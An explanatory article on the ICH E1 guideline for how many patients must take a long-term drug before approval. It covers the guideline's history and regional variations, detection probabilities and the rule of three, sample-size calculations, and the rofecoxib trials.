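# The ICH E1 guideline on how many patients must take a new drug before approval

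## What the guideline asks for

ICH E1 is an international guideline on how many people should take a new medicine, and for how long, before a regulator decides whether to allow its sale. It covers medicines for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening, such as arthritis or hay fever. It recommends that about 1,500 people take the medicine in total, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. Regulators and drug companies from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on these figures in 1994, and the guideline is still current.

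### How a drug reaches approval

A company tests a new drug in the laboratory and in animals before asking the national regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to give it to people. Human trials then run through three phases with increasing numbers of subjects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. FDA's *Step 3*, a public introduction to clinical research, gives the usual sizes. Phase 1 enrols 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, for several months and shows how much of the drug the body tolerates. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients with the disease and lasts up to two years. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients, lasts one to four years and provides most of the safety data. The company then sends its results to FDA, whose reviewers judge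 whether the drug is safe and effective for the proposed use, whether the labelling is appropriate and whether the manufacturing is good enough.

The safety database is everyone who took the drug in those studies, plus the records of what happened to them. Exposure means having received the drug, and regulators measure it by number of people and length of treatment. The guideline calls a harmful event during treatment an adverse drug event (ADE), whether or not the drug caused it. A heart attack in a trial patient goes into the database even if the patient would have had it without the drug.

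The number of patients studied limits what anyone can know about a drug's risks at approval. An adverse drug event that affects one user in 10,000 will probably not appear among 1,500 people, yet it will produce about 100 cases once a million people take the drug. The length of treatment and the choice of patients also limit what trials can show. A harm that takes two years to develop cannot show up in people who took the drug for six months. In *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), a guidance document for companies, FDA notes that trials sometimes leave out the very old, people with other diseases and people on other medicines, all of whom may take the drug once it is on sale. FDA also accepts that some risks will come to light only after approval, however rigorous the testing.

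Regulators therefore keep collecting safety information after a drug is on sale, which is called post-approval surveillance. According to FDA's *Step 5*, doctors, patients and manufacturers in the United States report problems through the MedWatch programme, and the Sentinel system searches large databases of health records and insurance claims. Medical Xpress (2017) reported on a study of more than 200 drugs that FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Nearly a third had a safety event after approval. The study counted both boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and ordinary safety communications, so the figure does not mean that a third of new drugs proved dangerous.

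Researchers design phase 3 trials to find out whether a drug works, and the safety database is largely a by-product. These trials have become a less dependable source of safety data as companies run fewer of them. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that, from 2017, American approvals were most often based on one study. In February 2026 two senior FDA officials announced a single main trial, with confirmatory evidence, as the default (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). The agency's revised draft guidance later that year made the single trial a routine route to approval but did not call it the default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance*. In its summary of the draft, the law firm McGuireWoods warned companies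 that a trial large enough to show effectiveness may not yield an adequate safety database. A company that ran a single phase 3 trial with 300 patients on the drug would need well over 1,000 more people from other studies, including the earlier phases, to reach E1's total.

### Who wrote E1, and when

ICH originally stood for the International Conference on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals for Human Use ("Council" has since replaced "Conference"). Its purpose was to reduce differences in what regulators required from region to region. FDA's *Guideline on the Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), the notice that brought E1 into use in the United States, names six sponsors: the drug regulators of the European Union, Japan and the United States, and an industry association from each region. The companies that would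 have to recruit the patients were therefore represented alongside the agencies that would judge the results. ICH has since grown to 25 members and 41 observers, according to Regulatory Focus.

The ICH Steering Committee released the draft of E1 for consultation (Step 2 of the ICH process) on 27 October 1993, and FDA published it for American comment on 1 March 1994, with a deadline of 16 May. The committee adopted the final text (Step 4) in October 1994. FDA published that text on 1 March 1995, and it took effect the same day. The European Union's medicines committee approved it in November 1994 and brought it into operation in June 1995, according to the cover of the *Note for Guidance on Population Exposure* (1995) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). More than thirty years later, FDA still lists *E1A The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) as "final" guidance,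 and EMA's *ICH E1 Population exposure* presents the document as the current version.

Although E1 is about drug safety, the "E" stands for ICH's efficacy series, which covers studies in people. The safety series deals mostly with toxicity testing in animals and in the laboratory. American documents often call the guideline E1A.

### The text, in order

ICH's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1994) covers drugs for the long-term treatment of non-life-threatening diseases, where long-term means "chronic or repeated intermittent use for longer than 6 months". This includes drugs that patients take on and off, and FDA later read it as covering any drug whose separate courses add up to six months or more. The guideline doesn't cover a painkiller used for a week after surgery, or a cancer drug for patients who would otherwise die soon. FDA considers it hard to give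 a general target for the number of patients who should take a short-term drug, because the uses of such drugs range from mild headache to acute stroke.

ICH expects a company to characterise well those ADEs that have a cumulative incidence of about 1% over three months, meaning that about one person in every 100 has had the event by the end of the third month. It does not expect a company to characterise rare ADEs, such as those that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. If all 1,500 people in a database took the drug for three months, an ADE at the 1% rate would produce about 15 cases, which is enough to describe it. An ADE that affected 1 in 1,000 people would produce only one or two cases, from which a reviewer could learn little.

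The guideline states no expectation for an early ADE whose rate falls between the two, such as one that affects 1 patient in 300. If the rate of an ADE changes over a longer period, companies "may need" to characterise it, depending on its severity and its importance to the balance of risk and benefit. The guideline does not define "characterise", though the word must mean more than seeing a single case.

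ICH E1 next addresses whether the drug caused an event. Most of the events in a safety database also happen to people who do not take the drug, and their frequency in similar untreated people is the background rate. A concurrent control, meaning a comparison group treated over the same period without the new drug, helps researchers separate the drug's contribution from the rest. If the control group takes a placebo, they can compare the rate on the drug directly with the background rate. If it takes another active drug, they can compare the two drugs but cannot measure the background rate. Judging cause is harder without a concurrent control, and ICH acknowledges that long studies frequently have none.

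FDA's 2005 guidance shows when this gap causes problems. Severe liver injury and aplastic anaemia (a failure of the bone marrow) hardly ever arise spontaneously, so a well-documented case with no other likely explanation is a warning sign even without a control group. But sudden death is common enough among patients with heart disease that only a comparison can reveal an increase. The same is true of asthma attacks in a trial of an inhaled asthma drug, because the adverse drug event looks exactly like the disease.

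The guideline then lists eight numbered points of agreement. The first three are general: a common standard is useful; it should be based on experience, statistics and practicality; and knowledge of how ADEs relate to length of treatment is incomplete. The fourth, fifth and sixth contain the numbers.

| Group | People | What the group is for | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month cohort | 300 to 600 | To see whether the more frequent ADEs become more or less common with time, and to observe delayed ADEs at rates of roughly 0.5% to 5% | Dose levels intended for clinical use |
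| One-year cohort | 100 | To look for ADEs that worsen with time, and for serious ones that begin only after six months | Dose levels intended for clinical use; prospective studies designed to give at least one year of exposure |
| Total | About 1,500 | No separate purpose stated | Short-term exposure counts |

ICH did not word any of these numbers as a strict minimum. It "anticipated" the total, said that 300 to 600 patients should "usually" be adequate, and called 100 patients for a year "acceptable".

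The groups overlap, since a patient treated for a year belongs to all three. A company could therefore meet the figures with 1,200 people who took the drug for less than six months, 200 who took it for between six months and a year, and 100 who took it for a full year. Patients may take the medicine for decades, but 14 out of 15 people in that database would have taken it for less than a year. ICH chose these figures because the information then available indicated that most adverse drug events first occur, and are most frequent, within the first few months of treatment.

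According to the guideline, if none of the 100 patients in the one-year cohort has a serious ADE, there is "reasonable assurance" that the true cumulative incidence over the year is no greater than 3%, which matches the statistical rule of three. This is modest comfort for patients, because the same result is compatible with a drug that seriously harms almost 3 in every 100 users within a year.

The dose condition prevents a company from filling the longer cohorts with patients on doses too low to reveal anything. ICH applies it to the six-month and one-year cohorts but not to the total of 1,500, so a volunteer who took a single dose in phase 1 could count towards that total. Since 2005, FDA has recommended that the total include only people from repeated-dose studies, because ADEs of concern, including liver damage and blood disorders, often do not appear after a single dose. It also wants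 companies to count patients who took more than the dose proposed for sale, since their records are highly informative about safety.

The guideline asks that the one-year cohort of 100 patients come from prospective studies, in which researchers set out the plan first and then follow patients forward in time. Sponsors therefore cannot assemble the 100 afterwards from the files of patients who happened to stay on the drug. The guideline does not call for a control group, so adverse drug events (ADEs) may be hardest to interpret in the patients with the longest exposure.

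The seventh point lists circumstances that call for more patients, or occasionally fewer, and the eighth deals with the timing of applications.

### Legal force and regional differences

E1 is advice, and FDA stated in its 1995 notice that the guideline confers no rights on anyone and does not "operate to bind FDA in any way". Its status was weaker than that of earlier guidelines, which FDA issued under a regulation that made them acceptable to the agency without making them legal requirements. FDA was rewriting that regulation, so it issued E1 outside it. FDA also softened some of the wording. ICH wrote that companies "must" submit the one-year data before approval in the United States, and FDA changed this to "should" in the notice. FDA's separate reprint, *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), has "should" in that sentence but "must" in the next one, on priority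 drugs, so one can't infer much from the choice of verb.

The binding rule in the United States is a statute that requires adequate tests, by all methods reasonably applicable, to show whether a drug is safe. The passage FDA quotes from it doesn't specify a number of patients. Reaching all three of the guideline's figures is neither necessary nor sufficient to persuade the reviewers. FDA advises companies to discuss the size of the safety database with the responsible review division by the end of phase 2, before the large trials begin.

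The three regions did not agree on the total number of patients. Japan accepted 500 to 1,500, depending on what was already known about the drug and its class. It accepted fewer patients before approval because it required companies to keep collecting safety data once the drug was on sale. As a result, some harms are discovered in ordinary patients instead of trial volunteers.

The regions also differed on when companies had to submit the one-year data. Companies could usually apply in all three regions with data from patients treated for six months. The United States and Japan required the one-year data before approval, and the FDA required them in the initial application for drugs it had designated as priorities. The European Union accepted them after approval, so a medicine for lifelong use could go on sale there before the regulator had seen data from a full year of treatment.

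Australia adopted the European version of the text but rejected this point. Its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), marks section 8 "NOT ADOPTED" and tells companies to include all the necessary safety data in the first submission, because the law sets deadlines for the TGA's decisions. It also reminds them that the guideline's list of exceptions is not exhaustive, and that they must consider in each case whether the proposed numbers are enough. The United Kingdom joined ICH separately in May 2022, after leaving the European Union. Its regulator, the MHRA, includes E1 without comment in *International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use*, a directory of the ICH guidelines it has implemented.

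## Calculating which event rates a safety database can detect

ICH chose its numbers partly by considering "the probability of detecting specified frequencies of ADE's", but the guideline contains no formula and only one result, the 3% limit for 100 patients. *Statistical Concepts in the Planning and Evaluation of Drug Safety* (O'Neill, 1995) reports that statisticians had paid the draft no attention. If a drug causes a harm in 1 user in 500, and the harm is otherwise rare, 1,500 users will very probably include at least one case. But that many people are far too few to show a moderate rise in something common, such as heart attacks.

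### The chance of seeing at least one case

Suppose that a drug causes some harm in a share p of the people who take it, and that n people take it during the trials. Any one of them escapes the harm with probability 1 − p. If one person's outcome has no bearing on another's, all n escape with probability (1 − p)^n, which is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. Otherwise at least one case appears, so:

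Detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a harm affects 1 user in 1,000, each person has a 0.999 probability of not experiencing it. The probability that none of the 1,500 people in an E1-sized database experiences it is 0.999^1500, or about 0.22. The probability of detecting at least one case is therefore about 78%.

When p is small, the chance of seeing at least one case depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of cases. If one case is expected, the chance is 63%. It rises to 86% for two expected cases and 95% for three. A company that wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one case therefore needs about 3/p people, which means 3,000 for a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 people and 30,000 for one that affects 1 in 10,000.

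### The rule of three

If none of the n people in the trials had the event, the drug may still cause it at a rate too low to have been seen in a group of that size. The conventional upper limit on this rate is the value of p that would produce no events among n people only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n.

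*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations. It took the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Eypasch and colleagues restrict the rule to groups of more than 30. For 30 people, the rule gives 10% and the exact figure is 9.5%. For 10 people, it gives 30% and the exact figure is 26%. The error is negligible at the group sizes in E1.

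The table applies both calculations to the guideline's numbers.

| People observed | Upper limit if nobody has the event (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one case if the true rate is 1% | If it is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 99.8% | 45% | 6% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | over 99.9% | 78% | 14% |

The one-year cohort of 100 patients has more than a one-in-three chance of including no cases of an event that affects 1 patient in 100. The six-month cohort, even at its larger size of 600, has a less than even chance of including any cases of an event that affects 1 in 1,000. Finding no cases among 1,500 people is very weak evidence against an event rate of 1 in 10,000.

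These figures are correct only if everyone in the group took the drug for long enough to have the event. The total of 1,500 includes people with short exposure, so the bottom row overstates how well the database can detect any harm that takes weeks to develop.

The 3 in the rule of three corresponds to 95% confidence. For 90% confidence the multiplier is 2.3, and for 99% it is 4.6, which raises the limit for a cohort of 100 with no events from 3% to about 4.5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a general formula that works for any confidence level, because researchers may want a different level for a small early study. The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, so software that reports a two-sided 95% interval will usually put the upper end at about 3.7/n instead of 3/n.

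### What the calculation takes for granted

Both formulas assume that each patient is an independent observation. A company violates this assumption if it counts the same patient twice, once in a 12-week trial and again in the extension study that follows. A contaminated batch that harms many patients at one hospital would also violate it. In either case, the database holds less information than the same number of independent observations would provide.

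The formulas also use a single rate for everyone. Patients can differ in their risk, provided that those in the trials are a fair sample of those who will eventually take the drug, because the formulas can then use the average rate. They overstate the chance of detecting a harm if the trials include too few of the people vulnerable to it. For example, a harm might affect 1% of users over 80 and nobody younger. If a tenth of future users are over 80, a representative database of 1,500 would include 150 such people and have a 78% chance of containing a case. If the company recruited only 30 of them but kept the total at 1,500, the chance would fall to 26%.

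Finally, the calculation assumes that doctors recognise every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of no events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. FDA's 2005 guidance gives examples of harms that patients seldom report without prompting, such as the effects of many antidepressants on sexual function. Routine monitoring tends to underestimate such effects or miss them entirely, according to FDA, which is why it often considers targeted questionnaires important. The upper limit could be corrected for missed cases if the fraction missed were known, but in practice nobody knows it. If doctors recognised only half of the cases, for example, 1,500 people would give the same information as 750 people under perfect observation, and the upper limit would double to 0.4%.

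The rule also works for parts of a database. If 150 of the 1,500 people are over 75 and none of them has the event, the limit for that age group is 2%, ten times the overall limit. A company that reports only the overall limit gives doctors a misleadingly low figure for their older patients.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding or otherwise combining the limits for separate events gives an overly pessimistic result. If none of 1,500 people suffered any of ten different serious harms, the rule can be applied directly to the whole set, giving a limit of 0.2% for the risk of suffering at least one. Adding the ten separate limits, each also 0.2%, would give 2%.

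When doctors first report an event after a drug has gone on sale, the company has to assign it a frequency. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, under regulatory guidance, companies should use the rule of three rather than the rate of spontaneous reports. With 1,500 trial patients and no cases, the rule gives 1 in 500, even if the true rate is 1 in 50,000. This figure is an upper limit, but readers expect an estimate, so a very rare event can look more common than it is.

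Some statisticians make the more basic objection that the rule of three ignores everything known before the trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for Bayesian methods, in which an analyst starts with a range of plausible rates (the prior) and revises it using the trial data. Suppose experience with similar drugs suggests a rate of about 1 in 10,000, and the analyst gives this belief the same weight as one case among 10,000 earlier patients. After 1,500 new patients without a case, the estimated rate falls only to 1 in 11,500, with a 95% upper limit of about 1 in 3,800. The rule of three, applied to the 1,500 patients alone, gives an upper limit of 1 in 500.

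An analyst who claims to know nothing about the event rate must still choose a prior. Two standard priors for this situation give different upper limits when there are no events among 1,500 people, about 1 in 500 and about 1 in 780. The paper advises analysts to be "candid" rather than "conservative" by stating their prior openly and using it. That is sound when good data exist for related drugs. For a drug with a new mechanism, the prior would be largely guesswork, and the company seeking approval would often be the one guessing. The rule of three avoids this problem because it has no prior that someone could adjust to get a better answer.

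### Why one case is rarely enough

A detection probability of 78% is the chance of seeing at least one case, but for most events a single case could easily be a coincidence. Reviewers want to see several, so that they can check whether the cases began at a similar point in treatment or occurred mainly at the higher dose. An unexplained liver failure in a young patient is an exception. Even one case would be alarming, because FDA regards such events as almost never spontaneous.

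Observing several cases of a harm is much less likely than observing one. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of two or more cases among 1,500 people is 44%, and the chance of three or more is only 19%. A 95% chance of at least three cases would require about 6,300 people, roughly twice as many as a 95% chance of at least one. With 1,500 people, the chance of seeing at least three cases reaches 95% only for harms that affect at least 1 user in about 240.

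One case also gives only a rough idea of how common the event is. A single case among 1,500 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 59,000 to 1 in 270. Among a million users, that would mean between about 17 and 3,700 cases. The rule of three applies only when there are no cases. The corresponding one-sided upper limit is about 4.7/n after one case and 6.3/n after two, and finding the limits for much higher counts requires a table or a computer.

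The database gives much better estimates for common events. If 15 of 1,500 people have an event, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 1.6%, so a doctor can reasonably tell a patient that roughly 1 person in 100 has this problem. The same 1% rate is far less certain in the smaller groups. Six cases in 600 people give an interval of about 0.4% to 2.2%, and three cases in 300 give 0.2% to 2.9%. One case among the 100 people treated for a year is consistent with any rate up to about 5%.

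The total of 1,500 therefore suits ICH's aim of characterising events at the 1% rate, if enough people stay on the drug for three months. If only 900 do, nine cases give an interval of about 0.5% to 1.9%, which is still usable. All these intervals describe how often the event happens to people on the drug, whether or not the drug caused it.

### When the event also happens without the drug

*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller that was already on sale. The researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients and look for liver problems. If they saw none, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 patients to have liver problems whichever painkiller they received, so the chance of seeing none was practically zero. They therefore added a control group of similar size that had not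 received the drug, and a larger comparison group from another period.

Once an event has a background rate, the useful quantity is the difference between two groups. Let p₀ be the rate without the drug and p₁ the rate with it. The usual approximate formula for the number of people in each group is:

n per group = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventions. Researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which contributes 1.96. They also usually ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result when the difference is real, which contributes 0.84. Adding the two and squaring the sum gives about 7.85. The expression in square brackets measures how much the two rates vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the difference, so detecting a small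 difference takes a very large number of patients.

Suppose a trial gives 750 people the drug and 750 a placebo, and the expected event rate on placebo is 1%. If the drug raises the rate to 3%, the term in brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0291, or 0.039. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.02² gives about 765 people per group. A trial with 750 per group therefore has 80% power only if the drug roughly triples the rate. At that rate, the trial would produce about 23 cases on the drug and seven or eight on placebo.

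If the drug only doubled the rate, the same trial would have a 36% chance of a significant result. To raise that to 80%, the company would need about 2,300 people per group. Even if the company compared all 1,500 people on the drug with 1,500 on placebo, it could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if the rate reached about 2.3%.

The limits remain severe even when the background rate is zero. If the groups are equal in size and no cases occur on placebo, a significant result requires six cases on the drug, because five cases would all occur in the same group by chance slightly more than 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of at least six cases among 750 people on the drug, the true rate must be about 1%. An event that affects 1 user in 1,000 therefore has a good chance of appearing at least once in an E1-sized database, but almost no chance of producing a significant difference in a trial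 of this size.

When a rare event also occurs without the drug, detecting an increase takes more patients than most companies can enrol. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) calculates that a study would need 23,511 people per group to detect a doubling of an event that normally affects 1 person in 1,000. The formula above gives nearly the same number. Detecting a tripling would take 7,832 people per group, and a tenfold rise 1,059. If the event normally affects 1 person in 5,000, detecting a doubling would take 117,697 per group.

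Duijnhoven and colleagues use the diabetes drug rosiglitazone as a real example. A 2007 analysis that combined many trials found heart attacks in about 36 of every 10,000 patients in the control groups, and estimated that the drug raised the odds by 43%. European regulators later suspended the drug and FDA restricted it. A single trial would need about 60,000 patients, 30,000 per group, to demonstrate an increase of that size. Duijnhoven and colleagues conclude that combined analyses and observational studies are more feasible for such outcomes. However, observational studies can be biased because doctors may prescribe a drug to people already at higher risk, and researchers may be unable to remove that bias completely.

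A trial of celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, came close to the example with 750 people per group. *Cardiovascular risk associated with celecoxib in a clinical trial* (2005) compares two doses with placebo in 2,035 people who had previously had growths in the bowel. According to a summary from NEJM, the journal that published the trial, 7 of 679 people on placebo (1%) and 16 of 685 on the lower dose (2.3%) died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure. The rate on the lower dose was more than twice as high, but a simple comparison of the two groups falls just short of significance, because chance alone would produce such a gap about 6% of the time. That result does not show that the lower dose carried no extra risk.

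A company can also mistake a chance difference for an effect of the drug. Trial doctors record hundreds of kinds of event. If a company tested 200 of them separately for a harmless drug, it could expect up to ten differences significant at the 5% level by chance, about half of them to the drug's disadvantage. In slides on planning safety analyses, FDA distinguishes events of special interest from the general search for unexpected signals. It advises companies to consider, before phase 3 begins, how they will define a case of each special event, how they will collect the data and whether the controlled period is long enough. A difference in an event that researchers named in advance deserves more weight than one they found by searching the results.

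### What the choice of control group settles

A trial that compares a new drug only with another active drug does not measure the background rate, so it can miss a harm that the two drugs share. If two painkillers both double the rate of heart attacks, the groups will have similar heart attack rates. FDA recommends a comparison with an established drug when the background rate is high, because a new drug studied alone may seem dangerous even when its event rate is typical of drugs already in use. Adding a placebo group would help show whether either drug causes the events.

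Companies often cannot keep patients on placebo for a year, especially if the disease is painful or other treatments work. FDA observes that in many programmes almost all the long-term data come from studies without a control group. This makes events in the one-year cohort hard to interpret. Suppose that 1% of similar patients have a heart attack each year, and that the company follows 100 people on the drug for a year. If the drug has no effect, the chance of exactly two heart attacks is 18%. If it triples the rate, the chance is 23%. These chances are so close that seeing two heart attacks gives a reviewer almost no evidence about whether the drug triples the rate.

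Records from outside the trial can supply a background rate, but the patients in them may not be comparable to those in the trial. Trials often exclude people who have recently been ill, so the background rate in a trial may be well below the rate in the general population. A drug could double the risk among trial patients and only raise it to the rate in the outside records. Patients who do badly on a drug also tend to stop taking it, which leaves a healthier group to complete the year.

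A cohort with no cases avoids this problem. If nobody has a heart attack, the drug cannot have caused one, and the rule of three needs no control group. ICH's assurance about the one-year cohort relies on this. But events that the drug did not cause also count, so 100 patients with a chronic disease are unlikely to go a year without any events. If 5% of them would have some serious event in an ordinary year, the chance that none of the 100 has one is below 1%. The 3% limit is therefore useful mainly for one kind of event at a time, and only if that kind is uncommon in those patients.

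### Rofecoxib

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, had a far larger safety database than E1 recommends. It was a COX-2 inhibitor, one of a class of anti-inflammatory drugs that companies developed to avoid the stomach ulcers and bleeding older drugs cause. FDA approved it in May 1999 for osteoarthritis, short-term pain and period pain. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of FDA's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee in 2004 that the original database included about 5,000 patients on the drug and "did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke".

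FDA's reviewers had been more cautious. They found it hard to draw meaningful conclusions from a fairly small number of cardiovascular events among patients on different doses for different lengths of time, according to The Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*. They also wrote that further studies were needed. Kweder's statement is compatible with their caution, since a database can be too small to show a real increase.

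The first strong warning came from VIGOR, a trial that Merck ran in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to see whether rofecoxib caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an older painkiller. It did, but the patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks. VIGOR had no placebo group, because untreated patients would have suffered and left the study, so the result could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen was protective. Its *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005) still cited earlier analyses that showed no discernible difference between rofecoxib and either placebo or painkillers other than naproxen. VIGOR also used 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use, so its relevance to ordinary patients was open to dispute.

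A placebo-controlled trial that Merck had started for another purpose settled the question. APPROVe tested whether three years of rofecoxib would prevent new polyps in people who had recently had a polyp removed from the bowel. These people did not need a painkiller, so half could take a placebo for years without suffering for it. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that the investigators recruited patients at 108 centres in 29 countries. They excluded anyone with a heart attack in the previous year, a stroke in the previous two years or uncontrolled high blood pressure. They randomly assigned 1,287 people to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 to identical-looking placebo tablets.

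Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking the drug. The doctors reported serious events that might involve a blood clot, such as heart attacks and strokes, in 77 people on rofecoxib and 44 on placebo. Committees of outside specialists, who also did not know each patient's treatment, checked the reports against fixed definitions. They confirmed 46 cases on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, about 60% of the reports in each group. Because the committees applied the same standard to both groups, the cases they rejected could not account for the difference.

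Bresalier and colleagues reported the results per patient-year (one person followed for one year) because people stayed in the trial for different lengths of time. The rate was 1.50 confirmed events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo. After adjustment for the timing of events, the risk on rofecoxib was 1.92 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.11. The trial showed that the drug raised the risk, but the increase could plausibly have been anywhere from about a fifth to a tripling.

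The estimates for small subgroups were too imprecise to be useful. Among people with a history of heart or artery disease, the risk on rofecoxib was 9.59 times as high, with a confidence interval from 1.36 to 416. Ten people died in each group overall, too few for the trial to detect anything but a very large difference in deaths. Bresalier and colleagues reported that the increase in risk began after 18 months, but the trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found no substantial change in the relative risk over time.

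These rates can be used to estimate what smaller databases could have shown, assuming that the risk was the same from the first day of treatment. E1's one-year cohort of 100 would be expected to have 1.5 events on rofecoxib and 0.8 without it, with a 22% chance of no events on the drug. If Merck's 5,000 patients had each taken the drug for three months, they would have had about 19 events, against 10 in a placebo group of the same size. A trial with those expected numbers would still have had only about a 40% chance of a significant result.

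In APPROVe, about 3.6% of the patients on rofecoxib and 2.0% of those on placebo had a confirmed heart attack, stroke or other clotting event. A trial designed to detect a difference of that size with 80% power would need about 1,700 people per group, some 400 more than APPROVe had. The added risk for an individual patient was small, at about 0.7 events per 100 patient-years, but the same increase among a million people taking the drug for a year would mean about 7,200 additional events. In September 2004 the safety board recommended stopping the trial two months early, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide after more than five years on sale.

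## Deciding how many patients to follow for six months and for a year

E1's total of 1,500 includes people who took a single dose, but they can reveal only harms that appear almost immediately. ICH therefore set separate numbers of patients to be followed for six months and for a year. Whether those numbers are large enough depends on how a drug's risk changes over time.

### Four ways for risk to change with time

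On a graph with the time since the first dose along the bottom, the height of the curve is the monthly risk, meaning the chance that someone who has not yet had the event will have it in the next month.

Allergic swelling usually comes on within hours or days of starting a drug. The risk starts high and drops quickly, because people who can't tolerate the drug react early and the rest are unlikely to react later. Other harms are as likely in the tenth month of treatment as in the first. Judging from APPROVe's final analysis, rofecoxib's effect on the heart may have been roughly of this kind. If damage builds up with each dose, the risk starts near zero and climbs for as long as the patient keeps taking the drug. A drug that promotes cancer may not raise the risk above its background level until months or years after the last dose.

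Suppose each kind of harm affects 12 in 1,000 people within a year. In the table, the early risk halves every month, and the risk that builds up rises in proportion to time on the drug. For the late harm, patients take the drug for one month, and no cases appear until the last quarter of the year.

| Kind of harm | Shape of the curve | Cases per 1,000 by month 3 | By month 6 | By month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
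| Early | Starts high, falls quickly | 10.5 | 11.8 | 12 |
| Constant | Flat | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Builds up with dose | Starts near zero, climbs steadily | 0.75 | 3 | 12 |
| Appears after treatment | Zero for months, then a hump | 0 | 0 | 12 |

A three-month trial would detect nearly nine-tenths of the early cases, a quarter of those that occur at a constant rate and one in 16 of those whose risk builds up over time. Enrolling more people for three months would not help detect the late harm.

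Different harms from the same drug can appear at different times. *A multidimensional assessment of adverse events associated with paliperidone palmitate* analyses reports to regulators about a long-acting antipsychotic injection. The median time to onset was 14 days for tremor, 121 days for weight gain and 159 days for pneumonia. A company therefore has to consider timing separately for each harm it is worried about.

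### Why patient-years can mislead

Companies often report the total exposure in their trials in patient-years. If 1,200 people take a drug for one month, they contribute 100 patient-years, and so do 100 people who take it for a year. The two groups are equivalent only if the risk is constant. With the rates from the table above, they would produce these numbers of cases on average:

| Kind of harm | 1,200 people followed for one month | 100 people followed for one year |
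|---|---|---|
| Early | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Constant | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Builds up with dose | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Appears after treatment | 0 | 1.2 |

If neither group had any cases, the rule of three would give both the same upper limit of 3 events per 100 patient-years. For the larger group, this limit would apply only to the first month. One could conclude from that group that the risk in the first month is below 1 in 400, but the risk in month 12 would still be unknown.

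The same arithmetic can hide an early harm. In the example, the rate is 7.2 cases per 100 patient-years in the first month but only 1.2 over the full year. A company that adds a long extension study, whose patients have already passed the riskier first weeks, will report a lower rate even though the drug is no safer. A reviewer should therefore ask for the rate in each period of treatment and the number of patients still under observation at the start of that period. E1 avoids the problem in its longer cohorts by counting the people who reach six months or a year, not their combined time on the drug.

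### Do most adverse drug events come early?

E1 keeps the groups followed for six months and for a year small on the premise that most adverse drug events first occur within "the first few months". FDA's introduction to the text gives the period as three to six months. The guideline cites no study for either description. ICH knew that its information was incomplete. It called for further research on different classes of drug and described the number of patients to follow for a year as "to a large extent a judgment".

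Most of the later evidence comes from reports that regulators collect after approval. In *Assessing the real-world safety of fenofibric acid for hyperlipidemia*, 84% of the adverse events reported for this cholesterol drug began within three months. The pattern is weaker for two drugs that act on the immune system. *Safety of Sarilumab in the treatment of rheumatoid arthritis* found that half of the events began in the first 30 days, but 16% began after 360 days, beyond the end of E1's longest cohort. *Adverse Event Profiles of Adalimumab in Children* reports a median time to onset of 124 days across 40,126 cases in patients of all ages, and a quarter of the events began after day 301.

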